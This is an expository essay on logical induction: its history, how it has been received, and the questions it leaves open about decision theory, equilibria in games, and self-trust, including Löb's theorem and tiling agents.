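It is unclear how much Sawin and Demski's 2013 impossibility theorem helped Garrabrant, who was just starting then. It showed that he would have to give up Gaifman inductivity, which could have saved him years of searching. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public, Taylor described the work as turning a vague problem into formal requirements and algorithms, with some possibility and impossibility results on the way. But Garrabrant doesn't mention the theorem in his history, and neither of his two tests required Gaifman inductivity. He was working with one of its authors, so it may have influenced him without his saying so.

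A different conflict held him up, and it turned out not to be real. According to MIRI's announcement, the simple algorithms for recognising logical patterns seemed "quite incompatible" with those for recognising statistical patterns, but nobody had proved that they were. If the group had treated this impression like Sawin and Demski's theorem, they would have dropped one of the two demands and missed the result.

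### Is this just hindsight?

Some of this account doesn't depend on hindsight, because the group stated the problem in writing before anyone solved it. The 2015 paper ends with the question of whether a machine could pass the general Benford test while its credences also converged to coherent values. Garrabrant had his idea about four months later.

That shows the researchers knew what they were looking for, but it doesn't show they could have known they were able to find it. In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The five were logical uncertainty, choosing the best available action, learning about an environment from inside it, working out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. The speed of the progress on logical uncertainty seems to have been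 a pleasant surprise.

The same ingredients don't always lead to an answer. Christiano and colleagues also had agreed examples of good and bad reasoning and some exact coherence conditions, but they didn't find a suitable heuristic estimator.

A less flattering explanation is that hardly anybody had tried. Garrabrant calls it very lucky that he met Demski, who was almost the only other person working on the same thing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaifman, Hacking and others had worked on closely related questions, though they mostly studied coherence in the limit or ways of relaxing the rules. Perhaps the question could have been answered at any time since the 1980s if someone had spent three years on it. Since one success isn't enough to separate these explanations, somebody would have to write down the promising features of many unsolved problems in advance and see which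 problems were later solved.

### Does the answer also dissolve something?

The paradox about credences is that a bettor seems right to have credence 0.1 that a distant digit of pi is a 7, but the laws of probability require 0 or 1. Logical induction separates two meanings of "the probability of the claim", a price that changes from day to day and the limit it approaches. The price can be 10 cents today although the limit is $0 or $1, and only the limit has to obey the laws exactly. The paradox arose because people applied the laws, which describe someone who has finished reasoning, to someone who hadn't.

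Assigning probabilities to sentences instead of propositions removes another part of the puzzle. On Stalnaker's view, all mathematical truths express the same proposition, so it is hard to see how anyone could have different credences in them. But different sentences express these truths, and those sentences can have different prices in a market.

This does look like dissolving the question, but it isn't new to logical induction. Hacking and Demski had already stopped requiring full coherence before a proof arrives, and the hard part was saying what the credence should be until then. In their paper on delays, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor asked what the "correct" probabilities are for facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but not in practice. They then sidestepped this sharper question by studying outcomes that really are random, where the correct probabilities are well defined.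 *Logical Induction* returns to facts that aren't random and gives the question a definite answer, at least for long series of unpredictable claims, where the credences must approach the frequency with which the claims are true.

Dropping the demand for coherence on each day is also partly a concession. Requiring a program to know every theorem today was a mistake, because no program can. But a program can respect the logical connectives every day, as Eisenstat's prior later showed, so it is reasonable to object to credences of 0.9 in both a sentence and its negation. The criterion allows such credences for any finite time and doesn't show that the objection is mistaken.

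The result falls well short of Yudkowsky's standard, which requires describing the mental process that produces the question. Soares, writing for MIRI in 2018, claims only that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. He presumably means that anyone who learns patterns faster than she can prove theorems will end up with something like a logical inductor's prices. The criterion doesn't address whether human mathematicians have anything like a market in their heads, which is a question for psychology.

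### How others have judged it

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a "partial solution" that is theoretically interesting but impractical. Soares was bolder in October 2016, when he told the MIRI question session that it was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of his five problems, without saying which.

Opinion outside MIRI was mixed, though much of it comes second-hand from MIRI's staff. In the same session, Rob Bensinger reported that Scott Aaronson considered the paper important and theoretically interesting, but that reviewers of MIRI's work for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, were unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it. The reviewers may have been right about those results taken one at a time, since each solved half of a problem. Their reaction is also further evidence that the eventual answer was hard to predict.

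Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, say that logical induction addresses several problems in epistemology and probability. They also note that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated the wider body of work it belongs to. They mainly examine whether theoretical research of this kind makes advanced AI safer, and they distinguish four arguments that it does. The research might be useful incidentally, reduce confusion about minds and reasoning, let someone build a safe system from an exact specification, or let people predict how any given system will behave. Logical induction fits the first two best, since nobody could build a working system around LIA.

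Critics doubt that this is enough. Rice and Manheim cite Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who objects that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a real system to help make it safe. They also quote Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2017 that Solomonoff induction doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and that exact theories of reasoning may be too demanding to apply to any practical system. This challenges MIRI's use of Solomonoff induction as a precedent, though Soares maintains that it led to practical methods that combine many predictors. He and Dewey could both be right, because a theory can inspire useful methods without describing any system that people build. Dewey's complaint is about usefulness for AI, and someone could accept it entirely and still think that Garrabrant and colleagues had answered a question about credences.

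Later judgements concern the wider programme more than this result. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls a 2019 agenda by Demski and Garrabrant "highly speculative" because it depends on new breakthroughs in long-standing puzzles about self-reference and related matters. Logical induction shows that such breakthroughs can happen, but not how often they do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI had moved away from this type of research because it was increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Pessimism about the pace of the research gives no reason to think that the 2016 answer was wrong.

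## What does logical induction leave open about decisions?

A logical inductor's prices give a reasoner degrees of belief, but not a rule for choosing actions. The obvious rule is to use the market's conditional prices to calculate the expected payoff of each action, given that the reasoner takes it, and to choose the action with the highest. Each conditional price is the ratio of two ordinary prices.

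In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows that this rule can fail at a very easy choice. Each day a reasoner chooses between $5 and $10 and gets the amount she chooses. With some logical inductors, the prices eventually lead her to take the $5 every day. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $5 pays $5 and that taking the $10 pays nothing, so she takes the $5. The first bet is correct. The second was conditional on her taking the $10, so it is void and the trader gets its stake back. The trader can then place the same bets the next day.

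Better-informed traders can't correct this. Suppose the market gives only a 0.4 chance that she would be paid if she took the $10, so the expected payoff is $4. A trader who knows better can buy conditional tickets for 40 cents each. A ticket pays $1 if she takes the $10 and receives it, and refunds the 40 cents if she takes the $5. With $1 to risk, the trader buys two and a half tickets, which would gain it $1.50 if she took the $10 and received it. But she takes the $5, the deductive process releases this fact the next day, and the trader gets its dollar back. It can repeat the bet forever without being more than $1.50 ahead in any plausible world, so it doesn't exploit the market.

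The false belief can last only if the deductive process is slow to release the payoffs. If it has released "if she takes the $10, she gets $10" by the day she chooses, the trader can't lose in any plausible world, so it can buy 100 tickets on day 100 and 1,000 on day 1,000, and exploit the market. In the comments on Garrabrant's essay, Sam Eisenstat made the related point that an inductor that respects the logical connectives and is certain of everything already proven would take the $10. But he added that the example stands in for harder decisions, where no such proof is available in time and the reasoner has to generalise from experience.

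The price of "she takes the $10" also can't approach zero as fast as 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. If it did, a trader could exploit the market by buying n shares on day n, for at most $2 in total. This doesn't help her, because a bet conditional on her taking the $10 neither gains nor loses money on any day she takes the $5, however likely the $10 had seemed.

Garrabrant proved that some logical inductors fail, but not that LIA would. Eisenstat defended this kind of worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody can predict in much detail how a logical inductor's prices will move. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, though he called that a difficult question.

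### Trying actions at random

One remedy is for the reasoner to try each action occasionally. A program has no source of randomness, but it can still act in ways the market can't predict. In Garrabrant's version, she takes the $10 whenever the price of "she takes the $10" is below some small threshold, say 1 cent, and does the same for the $5. If the market priced her taking the $5 as near certain, the price of "she takes the $10" would fall below 1 cent and she would take the $10. The price therefore hovers around 1 cent, and she takes the $10 about one day in a hundred, on days that the market can't predict.

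The conditional bets now sometimes count. Each time she takes the $10 and receives it, the rich trader has to pay out on the tickets it sold. The trader eventually runs out of money, the market corrects its estimate, and she learns to take the $10 on all but about 1 per cent of days.

A reader of the essay asked whether it would be enough to make the market believe that each action had at least a small chance of being taken, without the reasoner ever having to act on that chance. Eisenstat replied that it wouldn't, because the misleading trader loses money only if the reasoner actually takes the action.

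An obvious drawback of exploration is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. Garrabrant worries more that an action may have a different value when the agent takes it at random than when she chooses it. Suppose that, besides the $5 or $10, she gets a bonus of $100 times the price of "she takes the $5". If she takes the $5 on 99 days out of 100, the price is about 99 cents, and she usually gets about $104. If she takes the $10 on 99 days out of 100, the price is about 1 cent, and she usually gets about $11.

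The market can't predict on which days she will explore, so the bonus is the same on those days as on any other. Whatever her habit, her experiments show that taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5. She learns to take the $10 and ends up with $11 a day.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have long disagreed about. One could argue that she is right to take the extra $5, because the bonus is already fixed when she chooses. But she would still be about $93 a day better off if she were the sort of reasoner who took the $5. She can't learn this from her experiments, because they only compare actions on days when the market expects her usual habit.

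Other kinds of learner have the same difficulty. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study programs that learn the value of each action from the rewards they receive. They prove that such a program can converge to a policy only if every action it takes is the best one given that policy. A policy of usually taking the $5 fails this condition because taking the $10 always pays $5 more.

Exploration can also destroy cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a reasoner faces an opponent of similar power who tries to copy her. When she explores by defecting at random, the opponent doesn't predict this and cooperates, so she does better. She learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it and defects too, and both end up worse off.

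### What would have happened otherwise?

If a deterministic program takes the $5, then asking what would have happened if it had taken the $10 is asking about an impossible situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that decision theory needs a good account of such questions, which are called counterpossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an intuitive reason for optimism. Until the deductive process rules out every world in which Fermat's last theorem is false, a logical inductor must have some credences about what those worlds are like. If the proof takes a long time to arrive, those credences are likely to be reasonable. But they do not prove this, and the limiting price of a refutable sentence is zero, so the conditional prices may end up meaningless.

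The criterion gives so little help because a tiny difference in price can make a large difference to a conditional credence. Suppose that "she takes the $10" costs a hundredth of a cent. Then "she takes the $10 and is paid" can cost anything from nothing to a hundredth of a cent, and across that range her credence that she would be paid, given that she takes the $10, goes from 0 to 1.

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried to give the market more to learn from. Roughly, his agent works out what other agents of the same kind did and also uses what various traders had predicted.

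### A wager on a digit of pi

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns facts that a reasoner might do better to ignore. He uses random bits that arithmetic leaves open, but a digit of pi works as well. Suppose each day's wager depends on a new distant digit, which the reasoner can calculate before she chooses between $5 and $10. A predictor can't calculate the digit, but knows what she would do in either case. If the digit is even, she gets only the money she takes. If it is odd, she also gets $100 if the predictor thinks she would have taken the $5 had the digit been even.

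Before she calculates anything, she can see that the best policy is to take the $5 when the digit is even and the $10 when it is odd. This gets her $5 on half the days and $110 on the other half, an average of $57.50. If she always takes the $10, she never gets the bonus and averages $10.

But suppose she has calculated that the digit is even. There is no bonus on even days, so she gains $5 by taking the $10. If the digit is odd, nothing she does now affects what the predictor thinks she would have done if it were even, so she takes the $10 then too. A reasoner who goes by her current prices therefore takes the $10 every day and never gets the bonus. Exploration doesn't help, since it only confirms that the $10 pays more on any given day.

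To do better, she would have to choose updatelessly, which means following the policy that looked best before she learned the digit, even after learning it. In a single wager on an even digit, she would be giving up real money because of what happens in a mathematically impossible situation, and one could object to that. Over many days, though, about half of the digits will be odd, and she can collect the bonuses on those days only by giving up $5 on the even days.

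Garrabrant thinks this sort of situation is common. Someone with no secret may refuse to answer a question, even though refusing does her some social harm, so that her refusals reveal nothing when she does have one. Poker players have similar reasons not to let their play depend too openly on their cards.

If the wager depended on a coin toss, a Bayesian reasoner could go back to the credences she had before the toss and use them to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its prices don't come from applying Bayes' theorem to initial credences, and its prices on the first day may be absurd.

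### Choosing a policy early

A reasoner who can't go back to a sensible starting point might go back part of the way. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes using the market's prices from two different days. On day 1,000,000, for example, the reasoner might use the prices from day 1,000 to choose a policy, a program that takes the latest prices and outputs an action. She would then run the policy on the prices from day 1,000,000.

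This works for the wager if the digit is too hard for the market to predict by day 1,000. The price of "the digit is even" is then about 50 cents, so the policy with the highest expected payoff is to take the $5 if the digit is even and the $10 if it is odd. The policy uses later prices to determine whether the digit is even or odd, but by then she has already chosen the policy.

A reasoner using this method also takes the $10 in the simple choice, because she occasionally tries other policies. She can even win a bonus from a predictor with less computing power than she has, as long as the predictor has time to work out which policy she chose. She then has a reason to choose a policy that the predictor will reward.

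The difficulty is deciding how early to choose. The earliest prices she could rely on are still chaotic, but if she waits too long, prices will already reflect the digit. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, since a reasoner who wants to ignore easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He found no principled way to pick the day and called the method "just a dirty trick". Richard Ngo later asked why she shouldn't use even earlier prices to decide how to use the early ones. That might help in practice, but someone would still have to pick the earliest day.

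Policy selection probably also fails at a problem called Troll Bridge, although Demski had not checked the argument in detail. A reasoner would like to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses as one of her random experiments, and not if she crosses because she expects to do well. The argument, which Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat, starts by supposing that she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Then she won't cross by choice, so if she does cross, it must be an experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge. She has shown that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true.

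Löb's theorem says that if a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on she crosses only as an experiment, which is when the troll is waiting. She reaches this conclusion even if she first believed that the bridge was safe. Choosing the policy earlier only delays her refusal, because the early prices will eventually reflect the proof too.

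We can easily say what would happen if the reasoner acted differently, because we see her problem from outside and can imagine putting another agent in her place. She can't do this from inside. Demski thinks there may be no single correct answer to such counterpossible questions, only the different views she gets from earlier and later stages of her own reasoning.

### Plugging in whole strategies

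Another repair tries to give the reasoner the outside view directly. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* has her consider a finite list of functions called embedders, each a guess about how the world responds to her way of choosing. She can plug a strategy, such as "always take the $5", into an embedder and estimate the payoff.

To choose an action, she first discards any embedder that doesn't predict her actual payoffs when she plugs in her own strategy. From the rest, she then picks the embedder that predicts the highest payoff for a reasoner who does her best in it, and acts as that reasoner would. If she gets less than she expected, that embedder is less likely to pass the next check.

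Suppose a reasoner is offered $1,000, and a predictor with less computing power than hers pays her $1 million if it expects her to turn the offer down. If she learns from random experiments, she finds that taking the $1,000 always leaves her $1,000 better off, because the predictor can't foresee the experiments. So she takes it, as the predictor expects, and ends up with only $1,000. With the correct embedder, she can see without experimenting that "always turn it down" gets $1 million and "always take it" gets $1,000.

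This optimism is risky when the list of embedders is infinite. For example, a button might give her an electric shock every time she presses it. One embedder predicts one shock followed by a dollar for every later press, another predicts two shocks before the dollars start, and so on. However many shocks she has had, some surviving embedder predicts a dollar on the next press, so she presses the button forever. The theory also treats each choice separately, so it can't plan a sequence of actions. It doesn't solve the wager either, because it considers the digit of pi only after she has learned it.

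The later essay shows that, even in a fair problem, a reasoner who picks the best strategy for an embedder can do worse than a strategy on her list. The original paper on the theory had claimed otherwise. Suppose she wins $1 whenever she makes the same move as an opponent who always uses the same probabilities as she does. "Always left" and "always right" both win every time. The original method gives equally good strategies equal weight, so she and her opponent each toss a fair coin and match only half the time.

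In a stranger counterexample, an agent repeatedly chooses between two closed boxes, one plain and one shiny. She values the shiny box itself at $10, and a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box she isn't going to take. She can calculate that someone else who always took the plain box would often find the money in it, so she keeps changing her mind and takes each box about half the time. She averages about $5, while someone else who always took the plain box, or always the shiny one, would average about $500 from the same boxes.

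The original paper counted a problem as fair if everyone who takes the same action gets the same payoff. This problem meets that definition, even though the predictor penalises one way of choosing. The later essay suggests considering only embedders in which the agent wouldn't wish she had been optimising for some other world. It leaves open whether the theory does as well as it should under this restriction, and the essay's author suspects that it does not.

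### Logical inductors playing games

In a game, each reasoner has to predict the others while they predict her. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria Kinda* considers several logical inductors of similar strength playing the same game every day. Under one further assumption, the long-run pattern of their moves approaches a correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody who knows her own move has a reason to change it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green does best to go because she expects the crossing traffic to stop, and a driver who sees red does best to wait.

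The proof adapts an argument from 1997 about players who make calibrated predictions. It groups the days on which the market made nearly the same prediction about everyone's moves. Because the prices are calibrated, the actual moves on those days match the prediction in the long run. Suppose a player turned left on some of these days because left was the best move given her prediction. A move that is best against each of several patterns of play by the others is also best against any mixture of them. So left was the best reply to the others' average play over all the days she turned left. The same holds for every player and move.

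The assumption is that in the limit, a player's own move gives her no information about what the others will do. It fails if one player is much stronger. Suppose two players each choose a side of a coin. The weaker player wins $1 if the sides differ, 1 cent if both are heads and nothing if both are tails. Her opponent wants the sides to match and can foresee all her moves except her random experiments. He matches her whenever she isn't experimenting, so she learns to play heads at those times and wins 1 cent. In equilibrium, she would choose heads or tails at roughly even odds.

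A commenter asked whether anyone had proved that the assumption holds in an interesting case, such as a game between two identical players. The essay gives no such proof, but it sketches how two inductors might plausibly reach a correlated equilibrium in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one has a rich trader that discourages swerving on even days and the other has one that does so on odd days, each learns to swerve when the other is going straight. The essay suggests that this pattern probably persists after both traders run out of money, because any driver who experiments by going straight on the wrong day crashes.

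*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a more recent work on agents that predict one another, draws partly on the same tradition. One of its authors listed Demski and Garrabrant among its inspirations, as well as older research on learning in games and reflective oracles, and said the team was mainly interested in systems that model themselves and other learners.

### Setting a standard for choices

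All these repairs start from a market's credences and try to turn them into choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea behind the logical induction criterion to the choices themselves. In each round, an agent picks one option from a finite list, estimates the reward it will get, which is always between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given, so it doesn't require an answer to counterpossible questions.

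The agent has to satisfy two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. For every margin above zero, the quantity

(sum of estimates up to round T − sum of rewards up to round T) / T

must eventually stay below that margin.

The second condition concerns hypotheses, which take the place of traders. On each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects the hypothesis on that round if the promise is higher than its own estimate. It may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis breaks its promises. To get this evidence, it tests the hypothesis by taking the recommended option on some rounds, and keeps a record:

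record = sum, over the tests so far, of (reward received − reward promised).

This record must fall without limit on the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis. An agent that meets both conditions for every hypothesis in a given class is a boundedly rational inductive agent.

The choice between $5 and $10 shows how the conditions work together. Count the $10 as a reward of 1 and the $5 as 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, it receives the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round onwards it has to estimate 1 every time. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it has to earn 1 on average, which requires taking the $10 on nearly every round.

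Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a problem in which any confident prediction of the agent's choice gives it a reason to choose differently. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose A in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent can't choose consistently here, because if it knows it will take A, it also knows B is worth more. But an agent that takes B gets nothing, while one that follows the hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" always gets the 0.5 it expects. An agent that meets the two conditions therefore learns to take A nearly every time.

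"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proves that some agents with limited computing power can meet its conditions for rationality. If one option always guarantees a certain reward, these agents learn to earn at least that much on average. The same holds for an option with a known mean reward if its rewards are random, or look random to a fast program. Two such agents playing a game can settle into a wide range of correlated strategies, provided each gets at least what it could secure on its own. They can therefore end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but are not guaranteed to.

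The agents are designed to maximise only the current round's reward, so the conditions rule out the best policy for the wager on digits of pi. Suppose an agent always takes the $5 on even days and so gets the $100 bonus on every odd day. Some hypothesis that can calculate the digits will recommend the $10 every day, promising $10 on even days and $110 on odd ones. It never breaks a promise, so the agent must eventually match its estimates, which average $60. But the agent earns only $57.50 on average, so it overestimates and fails the first condition.

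The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this and say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept when betting on Goldbach's conjecture.

### Deciding what to think about

A reasoner also has to decide which calculations to do. LIA doesn't make this decision, because it assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders mention, whether or not those sentences are relevant to what the reasoner needs to know.

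Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a logical inductor could help a separate program choose how to spend its computing time. A program working on Goldbach's conjecture could use a partly trained inductor to identify which other claims are likely to be related to the conjecture, and how. It would spend most of its time on those claims, and occasionally train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of its time. They describe these ideas as purely speculative.

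Such a program would have to estimate the value of a calculation before doing it, as the bettor did when her friend offered to find a digit for 3 cents. Each calculation would then be an action with an uncertain payoff, and the problem with the $10 could return. If the market's prices wrongly implied that a calculation was useless, the program would never do it, and bets on the result would never pay out. The program could try neglected calculations at random, but some of them might take more time than the program had.

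## What does logical induction leave open about self-trust and reflection?

A reasoner who puts off a calculation, or hands it to a faster machine, relies on reasoning she hasn't seen yet. People do this all the time. Most mathematicians would agree that if they prove Goldbach's conjecture next year, the conjecture is true. But a consistent formal theory usually can't prove the same thing about its own proofs.

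Garrabrant and colleagues start from the most obvious form of self-trust, in which a theory proves, for every sentence S,

if this theory proves S, then S.

If S is "0 = 1", which is false, the formula amounts to "this theory doesn't prove 0 = 1", which expresses the theory's own consistency. Gödel showed that a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem, which kept the reasoner from crossing the troll's bridge, extends this to other sentences. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, which would make the guarantee unnecessary.

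### Agents that approve their successors

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied the trouble this causes for an agent that designs other agents. Suppose a cautious machine presses a button only after proving in Peano arithmetic that pressing it is safe. It can build a faster copy that follows the same rule, but it must first prove that the copy won't press anything dangerous. It can prove that if the copy presses a button, then Peano arithmetic proves that pressing it is safe. It must then infer from this that pressing the button is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can't do so unless it can already prove that pressing the button is safe. It would therefore have to check every button itself, which is the work the copy was meant to do.

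Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent that can approve successors like itself a tiling agent, because the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. The first machine can get around the obstacle by using a stronger theory, which proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about buttons is true. It can then approve a copy that uses Peano arithmetic. But that copy can approve only a successor that uses an even weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

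Fallenstein and Soares (2015) discuss a more general task called Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. This is reasoning about an agent more capable than oneself without being able to predict exactly what it will do. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can be confident that the grandmaster will beat her. The builder of a successor needs similar confidence, based on how the successor reasons rather than on a list of its future actions.

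Logical induction replaces proof with high credence. Whether this avoids the obstacle depends on the credences a logical inductor develops about arithmetic and about its own prices.

### Trusting arithmetic up to any given length

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove that no proof of a contradiction has a million symbols or fewer, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. The same goes for any other length. Let Pₙ(S) be the price of S on day n, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

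Pₙ(Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols) → 1 as n grows.

If f(n) is 10ⁿ, for example, the sentence for day 50 covers proofs of up to 10⁵⁰ symbols, and there are far too many of those to check. But each day's sentence is a theorem and can be written down quickly, so provability induction applies.

A logical inductor can learn to trust stronger theories in the same way. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. But if they are consistent, it can prove, for any particular number of symbols, that they lead to no contradiction within that length. So an inductor that receives only theorems of arithmetic comes to trust set theory up to f(n) symbols by day n.

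These results are unimpressive on their own, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, because anyone could match them by assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But that person would keep trusting inconsistent theories for a very long time. If a program efficiently writes out a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0 as n grows, even if the shortest proofs of contradiction are much too long to find.

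The same inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. One could even condition the inductor's prices on Peano arithmetic being inconsistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues raise the possible objection that these are only predictions about whether a search will find a contradiction. Gödel's and Löb's theorems rely on self-reference, so the harder test is what a logical inductor believes about itself.

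### Knowing one's own prices

A program produces a logical inductor's prices, so the language of arithmetic has sentences about them. On day n the reasoner can set a price for "today's price of S is between 60 and 80 cents". The introspection theorem says that she learns to price such sentences correctly, except near the boundaries. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences Sₙ, limits aₙ and bₙ that an efficient method can calculate from the prices, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking towards zero, such that

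if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(Sₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(Sₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.

If Pₙ(Sₙ) is outside the limits by at least the margin, the price of the sentence in quotation marks is below εₙ instead. Suppose the limits are 60 and 80 cents and the margin has shrunk to 1 cent. If Sₙ costs 70 cents, the reasoner is nearly certain that its price is between the limits, and if it costs 85 cents, she is nearly certain that it isn't. The theorem doesn't cover a price of 79.5 cents, which is less than 1 cent from the upper limit.

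She can't do without the margin, because some sentences refer to their own prices. Let Lₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. As with the 50-cent version, traders gain by buying it below that price and selling it above, so they push the price towards 80 cents from both sides. Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result paradox resistance. For any fraction p between 0 and 1, if Lₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(Lₙ) < p, then

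Pₙ(Lₙ) → p.

The price gets so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell whether it will land just above or just below. If it landed below 80 cents on 95 per cent of days, for example, a trader could gain about 15 cents a day by always buying. So if the proportion of true sentences converges, it converges to 80 per cent, which matches the reasoner's credence of about 0.8 that today's price is below 80 cents. The reasoner can't be more accurate than this, because no efficient method can pick out the days on which the sentence is false.

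Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a credence below 80 per cent. If you become confident that the claim is true, your credence in it should drop, and if you become confident that it's false, your credence in it should rise. By 10 a.m. your credence is so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell what the scanner will show. Unlike the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which can't consistently be either true or false, the friend's claim does turn out to be one or the other, and you are merely unsure which.

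### Trusting one's later credences

To say what she expects a future price to be, the reasoner needs an expected value for a number she can't calculate yet. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define her expectation on day n as

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

If the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6. A more familiar method multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. But with that method, a reasoner who hadn't yet realised that X has only one value could get an expectation above 1, because she might give high prices to several values at once.

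In ordinary probability theory, a person can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction, because if she already knew that new evidence would convince her, she should be convinced now. Suppose a detective is waiting for a laboratory report on the murder weapon. There is a 0.5 chance that it will raise her credence in Miss Scarlet's guilt to 0.9 and a 0.5 chance that it will lower it to 0.3. Her credence today has to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

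Logical inductors learn to follow the same rule when their credences change because they have had longer to think. Write "now" for day n and "later" for some later day, such as day 2ⁿ. As n grows, the difference between the two sides of

P_now(S) ≈ E_now(P_later(S))

approaches zero, where S is the nth sentence in an efficiently computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues call this no expected net update. To see roughly why it holds, suppose that S costs 40 cents now but the market expects it to cost 60 cents later. A trader can buy a share in S for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay out whatever the later price turns out to be. When the later day comes, it sells its share in S at that day's price, which is also what it owes on the bundle. It keeps the 20 cents, whichever way the price moved.

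This is still a weak kind of trust. Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.5 in S and is certain that by next year she will have worked out whether S is true and will believe the opposite. Her credence next year will be 0 if S is true and 1 if it is false. Her expected credence is therefore 0.5, the same as now, so she obeys the rule even though she expects to be completely wrong.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Put roughly, it says that

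P_now(S, given that P_later(S) > p) ≳ p,

where the curved sign means "is at least", apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If the reasoner learns that she will later be more than 95 per cent confident in S, her credence now, given that information, should be at least about 0.95. The reasoner who expects to be completely wrong fails this test, because given that she will later be certain of S, her present credence in S is 0.

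A trader can enforce this too. Suppose "S will later cost more than 95 cents" costs 20 cents now, while "S is true and will later cost more than 95 cents" costs only 10 cents. Then the credence in S, conditional on S later costing more than 95 cents, is 0.5, which is far too low. The trader buys one share in the longer sentence for 10 cents and sells 0.95 of a share in the shorter one for 19 cents, which leaves it 9 cents ahead. If S doesn't later cost more than 95 cents, both sentences are false and the trader keeps the 9 cents. If it does, the share in the longer sentence is worth the same as a share in S. The trader then sells a share in S for more than 95 cents, which covers the 95 cents it owes on the shorter sentence.

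The last step has a catch, because the trader has to sell at any price above 95 cents and do nothing at any price below it. Strategies have to be continuous, so it can only phase in its order as the price rises. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "P_later(S) > p" with a blurred one:

E_now(1(S) × Ind(P_later(S) > p)) ≳ p × E_now(Ind(P_later(S) > p)).

Here 1(S) is 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false. The continuous indicator Ind is 0 when the later price is at or below p, and rises steadily to 1 as the price increases from p to a small margin above it.

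With a sharp condition, the theorem would be false, and the reasoner would be wrong to obey it. Let S be a sentence that is true exactly when its own later price is below 50 cents. If the reasoner learns that the price will be 50 cents or more, she knows that S is false, so her credence should be 0, not 0.5. She does better than her later self because she knows which side of 50 cents the later price is on, while her later self will still be unsure.

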